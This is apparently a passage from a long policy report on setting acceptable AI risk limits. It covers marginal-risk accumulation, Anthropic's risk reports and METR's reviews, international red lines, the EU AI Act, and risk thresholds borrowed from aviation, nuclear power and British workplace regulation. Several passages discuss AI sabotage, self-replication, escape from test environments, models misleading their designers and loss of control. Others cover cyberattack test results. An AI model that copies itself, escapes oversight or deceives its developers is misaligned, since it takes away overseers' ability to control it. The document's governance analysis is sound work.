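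Even without that spiral, small additions can accumulate. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1%, and every developer follows the rule that a new model may increase the existing risk by no more than a tenth. The first release raises the chance to 1.1%. The second developer takes 1.1% as its starting point and raises it to 1.21%. After ten releases, the chance is

1% × 1.1¹⁰ = 2.6%.

Every developer kept to the rule, yet the risk has more than doubled. The increase allowed per release also grows, from 0.1 percentage points for the first release to 0.24 for the tenth. After another ten releases, the risk would be 6.7%.

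A fixed baseline would prevent this. If a regulator capped the total at 1.5%, the first four releases would fit, but the fifth would exceed the cap. The regulator would then have to decide who may use the remaining room, because giving it to whoever comes first would reward developers for hurrying.

Anthropic relies on disclosure and extra approval instead of a cap. When it considers the industry's overall risk high and uses marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain how this affected the decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the trust must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, however small its own contribution. In the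 example, the public would learn that the chance had reached 2.6%, but the eleventh release could still go ahead.

### Letting developers judge their own case

The main objection to this approach is that a company with billions of dollars at stake will find its own arguments convincing. It chooses the claims and the evidence, and it decides when the remaining doubts are small enough. A weak step can also be harder to spot in a long, technical document than in a single test score.

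Supporters reply that independent reviewers can catch this. Under Anthropic's policy, a reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in the company, and its reviewers must have no close personal relationships with anyone there. They receive a nearly complete version of the risk report and publish their view of its reasoning, evidence and redactions, but the policy gives them no power to block a release. Anthropic has to arrange a review only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and leaves out so much that the public can't judge its conclusions.

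Several reviews in 2026 show how this works in practice. In February Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version and received a revised version on 3 March, which it expected to be similar to the public one.

METR's May review of the February risk report found Anthropic's case on automated research inadequate. Anthropic had counted a missing answer in its staff survey as a negative one, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

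This review supports both sides. METR could distinguish a bad argument from a false conclusion, which a pass mark can't do, and it expected Anthropic to correct the public report. But Anthropic had released the model months earlier based on a case that METR found inadequate, and the reassurance came partly from nothing having gone wrong since.

A reviewer's independence also depends on the terms of the work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But if a company can veto reviews, readers see only the ones it has allowed and can't tell how representative those are. The reviewers expected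 different terms in future.

METR had more freedom and much better access for its study of AI research at Anthropic, published in November. Brinsa reports that METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information. Anthropic could also redact anything non-public, but METR had the right to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

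That access let METR see that the public and private versions of the August risk report gave different impressions of how close the speed-up was to a factor of two, which readers of the public version alone could not have known. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Mowshowitz doubted the value of the reports until he read the August edition. He writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it revealed a lot that Anthropic didn't have to disclose, some of it alarming. His new view assumes that the company wasn't silently leaving out the worst.

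A reviewer can reduce that worry by writing its own assessment instead of grading the company's. METR did this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the danger of misaligned AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. An outside assessor chooses its own questions and can ask every company the same ones, though METR still needed all four companies to agree to take part.

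## The view that some capabilities and uses should be prohibited outright

Supporters of red lines believe that, for a short list of harms, no safeguard or benefit can make a dangerous model acceptable. Under all four earlier views, a good enough safeguard or a large enough benefit can.

Suppose a model would bring its users $10 billion in benefits but carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing an epidemic that kills a million people. If a regulator values each life at $10 million, the expected loss is

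0.0001 × 1,000,000 × $10 million = $1 billion,

and the release looks well worth it. A supporter of red lines objects that the million people never agreed to the bet, and that nobody could compensate them if it went wrong.

Other prohibitions apply even if the harm is reversible. A government that scored its citizens on their social behaviour might be able to show that this reduced fraud, and a later government could delete the scores. Opponents would still ban the practice because they think no state may treat people that way.

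Nobody can refuse every trade-off, though. A chemistry course slightly raises the chance that some student will make a poison, so a rule against any chance of catastrophe would ban chemistry courses. A workable red line has to prohibit an identifiable act or thing rather than a level of risk.

### The calls for a ban

Scientists have proposed red lines for years. The Universal Guidelines for AI, which hundreds of experts supported in 2018, included a duty to shut down any system that humans can no longer control. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing agreed on the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). They wrote that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval, or to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses. They also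 ruled out systems that seek undue power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or consistently mislead their designers about these dangers.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* followed in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They urge governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, offer examples of red lines but endorse none of them. They report that the same six dangers came up in each of their workshops: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children.

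The organisers also argue that red lines are the least that rival states can agree on. Governments can ban something if they agree that they don't want it, whereas to share a numerical limit they must agree on how likely a disaster is, how much harm it would do and how to test for it. In 2024 the leaders of the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. All 193 members of UNESCO have adopted a recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. Neither agreement is legally binding.

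Binding bans have proved much harder to agree on than non-binding ones. After thirteen years of discussion, UN talks on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules (Mills, *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, 2026). More than 100 countries wanted such rules, but Russia, the United States and Israel opposed them. In September, President Trump had told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). CeSIA complained that November's Paris declaration lacks teeth, Stanciuc writes. Two weeks later, with the Call's deadline five weeks away, the UN secretary-general was still asking for safeguards within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*,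 2026).

### What would show a breach

The Call's organisers divide red lines into limits on uses (what people may do with AI) and limits on behaviours (which they explain as what AI systems can do). It helps to separate behaviours from capabilities, because showing what a system does requires different evidence from showing what it is able to do.

An inspector proves that someone broke a ban on a use by examining the user. If the law forbids social scoring, the evidence is a database of scores, the contract under which an agency bought the software, or testimony from an official. The inspector needs access to the agency, which may be reluctant to give it, but doesn't need to know how the model works.

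The evidence of a banned behaviour is a record of what the system did. A log showing that a model copied its own weights to a server without permission would prove a breach, but proving that a model never does this is much harder. If it doesn't copy itself in any of 1,000 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, or 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a company running a million sessions a day could see up to 3,000 unauthorised copies daily, even if the trials perfectly resembled real use.

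A system can breach a ban on a capability without doing anything wrong. To test for self-replication, for example, testers would give a model access to its weights and a rented server, and tell it to copy itself. A model good at operating computers will probably succeed, so a ban on this ability could prohibit most useful AI agents. A ban on the behaviour would cover only agents that copy themselves without permission. One of the Call's examples would prohibit systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization", which could mean a ban on either the ability or the behaviour.

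The scientists' line on cyberattacks has the same problem. Read literally, it may already rule out models such as Claude Mythos Preview, which can often complete a simulated attack on a corporate network. But the signatories specified no test and had no power to enforce the line.

### Red lines already in force

The EU has the most developed set of legal bans. Article 5 of the AI Act, in force since February 2025, originally listed eight prohibited practices:

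- manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques in ways likely to cause significant harm;
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in the same way;
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits;
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security cameras;
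- inferring emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons;
- using biometric data to infer a person's race, politics, religion or sexual orientation;
- live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places, with exceptions.

A company that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban on scraping faces is close to a testable red line, because an investigator can look at the database and ask where the pictures came from. The ban on manipulation is harder to apply, because somebody must decide which harm is "significant". Police may use live facial recognition to look for abducted children or prevent an imminent terrorist attack, so lawmakers weighed benefits for at least that practice.

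*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that these jurisdictions also have more bans on uses than on capabilities, and enforce the bans on uses more strictly. Only about half of those bans are in binding law, and only about half come with a way to detect violations.

Companies have also set a few limits. OpenAI promises to halt further development of a model that reaches its Critical level for cyberattacks until the company has specified adequate safeguards. This is a capability threshold rather than an outright prohibition, because the halt can end. OpenAI describes the level in words and sets no pass mark for it.

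Anthropic's $200 million contract with the US Department of War prohibited using its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the US. According to the Call's organisers, Anthropic refused to drop those terms in early 2026. The refusal shows that a company can keep such a prohibition when a large customer objects. But to check compliance, Anthropic would need to know how the customer uses the model, and military customers keep much of their work secret.

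### Microsoft's proposal

On 8 December 2026 Microsoft's president called for legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities (Smith, 2026, *AI safety can't wait*). Smith said private companies should be barred from deploying AI designed to break encryption and from pursuing autonomous recursive self-improvement with unlimited compute and no meaningful human oversight (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law*). AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), from the organisers of the Call, had urged governments in September to limit self-improvement.

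Smith compares AI to nuclear power, where governments and national laboratories do most of the advanced research and release technology for commercial use once they understand it better. *Microsoft calls for 'legal limits' on dangerous AI tools* (Tilo, 2026) quotes him as saying that governments and societies should decide which risks to put "off limits to private parties". A government laboratory could therefore still build what a company may not. This would not satisfy someone who thinks a capability is too dangerous for anyone to have.

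The two prohibitions are also narrow. A company that trains a model to be good at mathematics hasn't designed it to break encryption, even if the model turns out to be able to do so. A laboratory could escape the ban on self-improvement by setting a large but finite compute budget and having an employee approve each round, unless the law defined "meaningful" oversight.

Microsoft's accompanying white paper, *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), is more cautious, recommending an "evidence-based conversation about whether" to place the most dangerous capabilities off limits. For autonomous AI research, it recommends "graduated boundaries", with stronger safeguards and limits as autonomy, capability and risk increase. That resembles a series of capability thresholds more than a ban.

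Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, accuses the company of double standards and of backing rules that would keep smaller rivals from catching up. The second charge is only partly fair. Microsoft wants to exempt models with downloadable weights from government testing to spare smaller developers, and Smith suggested that by 2029 or 2030 the most powerful computing might belong in a national laboratory instead of at companies like his own.

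### Chemical weapons, germs and landmines

Jackson and colleagues trace the idea of a red line to weapons treaties that differ greatly in what they define and how compliance is checked.

The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines defines them as mines designed to explode because of a person's presence, proximity or contact. A soldier can usually tell whether an object meets that definition. Members report their stocks and must destroy them within four years, apart from a few mines kept for training. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left because of the threat from Russia.

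Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as industry or medicine, and holds types and quantities that fit that use. A waterworks may therefore keep chlorine to treat water, but an army may not put it in shells. Because inspectors can't see intentions, the convention also sets numerical thresholds for listed chemicals. No country may hold more than one tonne of the most dangerous ones, even for permitted purposes, and factories must declare production of certain common industrial chemicals above 30 tonnes a year. An international body has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes, but its investigators found that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons after Syria joined the convention.

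The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar test of purpose but no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. Verification is difficult because a tank that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, and a small sample can multiply into a large stock.

General-purpose AI is most like the biological case. The same model can help a student or a poisoner, and someone can copy it in minutes or retrain it after an inspection. An inspector who finds no forbidden model in one building still knows little about what is stored elsewhere.

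Training a frontier model is relatively easy to notice because it takes a large number of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers how to catch states that secretly break an agreement, and predicts that this will be much easier if only the most capable systems matter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty whose first article prohibits superintelligence altogether. Since nobody knows how much further progress would produce it, the draft also prohibits work that materially advances toward it and puts chips that could be used for it under international supervision, with inspectors counting them to enforce the ban.

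### Whether "meaningful uplift" brings the threshold back

The main objection to red lines on capabilities is that most of them use words of degree. Jackson and colleagues point out that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" lack the numbers that enforcement needs. The scientists in Beijing likewise wrote "substantially", and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) refers to "significant capability uplift".

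Suppose a treaty prohibits any model that gives novices meaningful uplift in growing a dangerous virus. In a trial with a harmless substitute, 10 of 100 people succeed using the internet alone, and 14 of 100 succeed with the model's help. The difference is 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −5 to +13, so an inspector can't tell whether the model helped at all. A trial that could reliably detect a 4-point difference would need about 1,000 people in each group. Even then, someone would have to decide whether 4 points is meaningful, so the parties would still be arguing about a threshold, which the treaty was supposed to prevent.

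Supporters reply that governments can agree on a ban first and work out the measurements later. The Call's organisers leave definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. They note that in March 2026 the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban began listing ways to misuse AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in November that applying safety standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment", as Giella (2026) reports in *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves*.

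The history of chemical weapons supports this reply, but it also shows how long the second step can take. In 1925 governments banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but did not provide for inspections. A chemical weapons convention that included lists of chemicals, quantity limits and inspections came 68 years later. Its members can update the lists, and in 2019 they added the Novichok nerve agents, a year after an attack with one in England. Governments have yet to agree on inspections for biological weapons, more than fifty years after a separate convention on them.

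A ban without measurements works best when violations are easy to recognise. Firing mustard gas at soldiers clearly broke the 1925 Geneva Protocol, and a government that let an AI system launch a nuclear missile would just as clearly break a ban on doing so. Help with weapons research is harder to judge, because a model that is good at biology will give most novices some help. Governments could therefore ban certain uses now and add the details later, but they can't enforce a ban on a capability until someone chooses a test and a threshold.

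## How other industries fixed an acceptable level of risk, and whether it carries over

Aviation, nuclear power and British factories have had numerical limits on deadly risks for decades, and people who want limits for AI often cite them. Regulators reached these figures partly through rough assumptions and years of argument, so they are less precise than they look.

### One in a billion

Engineers who design an airliner try to keep the chance of each possible catastrophic failure to about one in a billion per hour of flight. The figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators reckoned that severe accidents happened about once in every million flight hours, and that faults in aircraft systems caused roughly 10% of them. System faults should therefore cause less than one severe accident in ten million hours. Checking the combined probability of every hazard proved impractical,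 so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, sets out the steps, which come to

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

If the regulators had assumed 1,000 possible failures, the limit would be one in ten billion. The calculation also starts from the risk passengers already faced, rather than from a judgment about how much they ought to accept.

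Less serious failures are allowed to happen more often. The limit is about one per ten million hours for a failure that could kill or seriously injure a few people, and about one per thousand hours for a failure that slightly increases the crew's workload.

Engineers can't confirm a one-in-a-billion chance of a crash per flight hour by flying, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need 333 years to complete a billion hours. Instead, they multiply the chances that individual systems fail. If an aircraft crashes only when two independent systems fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 40,000 hours, the chance of a crash in any hour is 1 in 1.6 billion. This works because manufacturers have long records of how often parts such as pumps and valves fail, and can check whether one fault could disable both systems.

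The FAA doesn't rely on calculated probabilities alone. With rare exceptions, it rejects any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however low the calculated probability of that failure. It also doesn't accept a favourable calculation if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The FAA considers it infeasible to assign probabilities to pilots' mistakes. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, it accepts a disciplined development process as protection against design errors, and expects more rigour where a malfunction would do more damage.

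The figure has since spread to aircraft very unlike Concorde. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the European regulator plans to apply it to small electric aircraft that will carry passengers over cities. The figure is still derived by assuming 100 possible catastrophic failures.

### Britain's upper and lower limits

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, divides risks into three regions. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) says that a member of the public should face no more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of death per year from an activity that others impose "in the wider interest of society". HSE considers a higher risk unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons. It considers risks below about 1 in a million per year broadly acceptable and doesn't usually ask for more precautions. HSE's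 *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces the three regions to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations.

The upper limit is 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public. According to the consultancy Risktec, HSE chose the workers' limit because it was close to the risk that high-risk groups already faced. Like aviation's figure, it was therefore based on existing practice.

Between the two limits, a company may continue only if it keeps the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). HSE bases its advice to inspectors on court rulings. In a 1949 case against the National Coal Board, the court held that an employer could refuse a precaution only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

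Suppose a chemical plant exposes each of its 1,000 neighbours to a 1-in-50,000 chance of death per year. That is an average of 0.02 deaths a year. A £2 million barrier would halve the risk for 25 years, preventing an average of 0.25 deaths. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the barrier is worth £500,000, a quarter of its cost. An ordinary cost-benefit analyst would reject it. Under ALARP, the company must build it unless a cost four times the benefit counts as grossly disproportionate, and HSE sets no fixed ratio.

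Few activities come near the upper limit, so ALARP usually determines how far risk must be reduced. In 1999/2000 the yearly risk of death was 1 in 12,984 for workers in farming, forestry and related industries, and 1 in 21,438 in construction. Both are less than a tenth of the limit for workers. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues) criticises the way British industry uses the targets. It is easy to mistakenly apply a limit on a person's total risk to each hazard separately. A neighbour exposed to 20 hazards, each at 1 in 10,000, has a total risk of about 1 in 500.

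HSE says its framework combines three principles. The first is that everyone has a right to a minimum level of protection, which justifies the upper limit. The second is that decisions below that limit should depend mostly on weighing costs against benefits. The third is that companies should use good current technology at every level of risk. The upper limit resembles a red line, except that it prohibits a level of risk rather than a particular act.

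### America's nuclear safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took seven years to settle its safety goals after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), by Hossein Nourbakhsh, recounts the process. An advisory committee proposed trial figures in 1980. The next year the commission held two workshops for industry, universities, public interest groups and others. According to the NRC, the questions there included "what degree of safety is mandatory or desirable". The commission published draft goals for comment in 1982, revised them in 1983, tried them out for two years, and adopted a final version in August 1986.

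The commission wanted nuclear plants to add no significant risk to anyone's life, and to be about as safe as rival ways of generating electricity, or safer. It measured the first aim in two ways:

- For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

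Accidents killed roughly 1 in 2,000 Americans a year, so the first limit comes to about 1 in 2 million a year. The commission chose 0.1% because, at that level, people living near a plant would have no special reason to worry. It added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant.

Review and comment changed the goals. The draft had averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles, which would have understated the risk to close neighbours because people far away face much less. The final policy also dropped the draft's limit of one large core melt per 10,000 years of reactor operation and its value of $1,000 for each unit of radiation exposure avoided. The advisory committee had worried that cost-benefit arithmetic would dominate decisions.

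The commission used the goals to help its staff judge whether its detailed regulations were strict enough. It did not let the goals replace those regulations or serve as the sole basis for licensing a plant. Koessler and colleagues propose a similar role for risk thresholds in AI, and note that other industries rarely use them in this indirect way.

### Behaviour, opinion and cost

The engineer Chauncey Starr's *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969) had already given a reason to base limits on existing risks. Starr assumed that society had found an acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of established technologies by trial and error, so accident statistics should reveal what risks people accept. He compared activities by deaths per hour of exposure and by their benefits in money, and concluded that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose,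 such as skiing, as from those imposed on them. He also found that the accepted risk rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

Starr later applied this thinking to reactors. According to the NRC history, he proposed in 1981 an upper bound of 100 deaths per million people a year, the level of risk that people normally accept in daily life. His design target was far stricter, about a hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards.

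*How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) asked 76 participants from the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. They generally thought that current risks were too high, and saw little connection between how risky an activity was and how much good it did. If they were right, society had not found the balance that Starr assumed. But they were willing to accept more risk from activities with greater benefits, as Starr had predicted. They were stricter about risks that were new, involuntary or poorly understood, and about accidents almost certain to be fatal.

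The two methods conflict because people's behaviour depends on what they know and what they can afford. Workers handled asbestos for decades without knowing that it damaged their lungs, so the fact that they kept working didn't show that they accepted the risk. Surveys avoid this problem, but respondents can demand safety without paying for it, and 76 members of one organisation aren't a representative sample of a country.

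Cost-benefit analysis does count the cost of reducing a risk, but ignores who bears that cost. The neighbours of the chemical plant may have lived beside it for years, which Starr's method would count as acceptance. If asked, they might want the plant to be ten times safer. The cost-benefit analyst would still reject the barrier. More data wouldn't resolve this dispute, because the three methods answer different questions. Koessler and colleagues observe that the choice between ways of judging risk often reflects an unstated ethical view.

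### A thousand deaths at once

A count of deaths leaves out some of the harm a disaster does. Suppose road accidents kill one person in each of 1,000 towns, while a burst dam kills 1,000 of the 2,000 people in another town. The death toll is the same, but the families of the road victims still have their neighbours, doctors and schools, whereas the dam's survivors have lost many of the people who would have helped them recover.

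The NRC's advisory committee tried to allow for this in 1980 by giving extra weight to accidents with many early deaths. It used a coefficient of 1.2, which as an exponent turns N deaths in one accident into

N^1.2 equivalent deaths.

Under this weighting, a single accident that killed 1,000 people would count as much as about 4,000 separate deaths. Critics reply that each victim matters equally. A regulator that pays four times as much per life to prevent disasters has less money left for road safety, so more people may die in total.

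People also react to what an accident reveals. In 1993 four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay, in the south of England. Britain responded by licensing companies that offered certain adventure activities to the young, although few people had died doing them, according to HSE's figures. An AI catastrophe could be both a major disaster and a threat that people don't understand, and *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* suggests that society may want stricter control of both.

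### Which parts carry over to AI

Some AI harms happen often enough for the aviation method to work. A bank can count how often its fraud detector misses a theft, compare that with its human staff's record, and set a limit. Regulators can count crashes by automated cars in the same way.

There is no such record for an AI-assisted epidemic. The nuclear industry also had few disasters to learn from, and it had no method for calculating a reactor's overall risk until 1975, when analysts began to combine the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. They could do this because they knew what each part did and how its failure would affect the others. Nobody can yet divide a language model into parts with known failure rates, so analysts would have to guess most of the inputs to a similar calculation, as with the estimate of cybercrime losses.

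Five large nuclear reactors have melted down, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, 2.5 times the NRC's draft limit of one per 10,000. The comparison is loose, because only one of the five was American and the reactor at Chernobyl had a very different design. For AI, it might take a similar record of disasters before anyone could check the estimates behind a limit.

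Deliberate attacks are an even bigger obstacle. The NRC left sabotage and the theft of nuclear material out of its 1983 goals because it had no basis for measuring those risks. The FAA applies its probabilities only to "statistically controllable" hazards. Unlike a faulty pump, a terrorist chooses the weakest safeguard and tries again after a failure. Limits borrowed from aviation and nuclear power therefore leave out much of what people fear from AI. A model that pursued its own goals would present the same difficulty.

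AI also changes faster than regulators can set goals. The NRC took about seven years to set its goals. Seven years before the end of 2026, the best-known language model was GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent page. An aircraft design can stay in service for decades, but an AI developer may replace a model before anyone has used it long enough to learn how it fails. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* attributes the lack of a stable scientific consensus to the pace of change. A limit on harm could outlast a particular model, but each release would need new evidence that it meets the limit.

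The people at risk may also get little in return. An airline passenger benefits from the flight that puts them at risk, but a farmer who has never used a chatbot could die in an epidemic that a chatbot helped to cause, while most of the profit went to investors elsewhere. HSE's stricter limit for the public partly addresses this unfairness. Koessler and colleagues note that American oil and gas facilities must similarly meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. But an epidemic can spread far from where it starts, so a regulator can't protect people by keeping the danger away from them.

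Starr's method has a related weakness when applied to AI. Millions of people choose to use chatbots, but this shows at most that they accept the risks they know about. It doesn't show whether everyone else accepts a small chance of catastrophe.

### Numbers for an AI catastrophe

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has proposed a limit for AI by starting from nuclear power. He argues in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025) that if an acceptable chance of a meltdown is one in ten million a year, an acceptable chance of human extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

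Russell starts from a limit for meltdowns that is a thousand times stricter than the NRC's draft limit for core melts. He then sets a limit for extinction that is only 10 to 100 times stricter than his limit for meltdowns. This is surprisingly lenient, because extinction would kill 800,000 times as many people as a meltdown that killed 10,000.

The conclusion also depends on how dangerous AI is now. Russell's multiples imply a chance of extinction of about 0.1% a year. Technology executives quoted in the same article put the chance of a catastrophe between 10% and 25% but gave no yearly rate. A 10% chance is about 0.1% a year if spread over a century and about 1% a year if spread over a decade. The argument doesn't depend on Russell's exact figures. Starting from the NRC's one in 10,000 would give a limit between one in 100,000 and one in a million, and a risk of 0.1% a year would be at least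 100 times higher than that. The argument is weak mainly because the 0.1% rests on opinion.

Extinction kills everyone, so each person's chance of dying from it equals the chance that it happens. Under HSE's limits for individuals, a 1 in a million yearly chance of extinction would therefore fall in the broadly acceptable region, although it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year in a population of 8 billion. A regulator would have to rely instead on society's wider concerns, which HSE's framework also takes into account.

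In 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and three students proposed that, before anyone argues about the limit, AI developers calculate the "Compton constant", the chance that humans lose control of an extremely powerful AI. They named it after Arthur Compton, who helped lead the project that built the atomic bomb. The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of the bomb destroying the Earth had exceeded about three in a million. Tegmark estimated that the chance of losing control in a race to build such an AI was above 90%.

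AI has no equivalent of the physics that Compton could rely on. Hans Bethe, who worked through that physics before the first nuclear test, later insisted that the explosion could not have set the atmosphere on fire. He could calculate how much energy the reaction would release and how quickly it would escape. Tegmark's group had to use games in which a weaker AI system supervised a stronger one, and extrapolate to systems that don't exist.

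The strongest objection to a limit such as one in 100 million is that no known method could show that a developer had met it. Testing would need about three million realistic trials without a failure just to show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of failure per trial is below one in a million. Engineers can't multiply component failure rates as they do for aircraft, and experts' estimates of the risk differ so widely that one developer could report one in 200 million and another 10% for the same model.

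Someone who shares Russell's view could reply that developers must prove their systems are safe, and that those who can't shouldn't build them. The limit would then act as a ban until the science improves. That would fit Russell's other views, since he signed a letter in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. But governments that adopted the number should then acknowledge that it is a ban and debate it as one. Like Anthropic, Russell doubts that one company could usefully stop alone, and he says investors would remove a chief executive who tried (Fortune, 2026).

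NDTV reports that Russell has also asked governments to set acceptable levels of risk "for each type of consequence". The FAA does this for aircraft with its severity bands, and the less severe bands may be easier to copy for AI. When the NRC found the consequences of a reactor accident too uncertain to calculate, it proposed a limit on core melts, which come earlier in the chain of events. A regulator could similarly limit how often, per million hours of operation, AI agents get out of a test environment or copy themselves without permission. Developers could count these events, which would be frequent enough to reveal a trend. But to derive the limit from an acceptable chance of catastrophe, the regulator would still have to estimate how often such events lead to catastrophe.

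## Whether test results are reliable enough to carry a limit

Every limit described so far depends on tests, except compute thresholds and bans on particular uses. Capability thresholds require scores, estimates of expected harm use scores as inputs, and safety cases use them as evidence. Tests of cyberattack skills show most clearly what can go wrong, because government testers have published their scores, budgets and methods.

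### What a test leaves out

Anterola and colleagues chose The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), for their minimum threshold. The target is an imaginary company with about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack.

In a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) list the ways in which this company is easier to attack than a real one. (CAISI is AISI's American counterpart.) Nobody is defending the network, and the attacker loses nothing by setting off alarms. The attacker also starts with access to the network, and the designers planted a route through it. A model that completes the attack can probably break into a small, badly protected firm, but the result is weak evidence that it could break into a bank.

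AISI has since built Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, using routes the designers hadn't intended. So the planted route is no longer a good reason to dismiss the earlier scores.

Another tester, Irregular, found more that the same model couldn't do. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges in which a model must find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium, 39% of the Hard and none of the Elite. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had solved 14%, 15% and 17% of the first three groups, doing slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones. Difficulty grades that make sense for people may not predict what a model can do, and a limit based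 on them, such as "solves Hard challenges", would have the same weakness.

In biology, no single test covers the whole process from plan to attack, and the later stages are the least tested. Anterola and colleagues found no agreed tests of how much AI helps someone turn a germ into a usable weapon or spread it.

Sometimes the problem is the wording of the threshold, because no test can settle whether a model meets a definition that the company itself doesn't take literally. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that, taken at face value, its threshold for help with novel weapons might already cover "many models". It said this very literal reading missed the risks it cared about, and judged that its newest model did not cross the threshold.

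### Getting the model's best work out of it

A tester wants to know the most a model could do for a determined attacker. That depends on the instructions, tools and time the model gets, so Jackson and colleagues prefer to assess whole systems, including tools and interfaces, rather than models alone.

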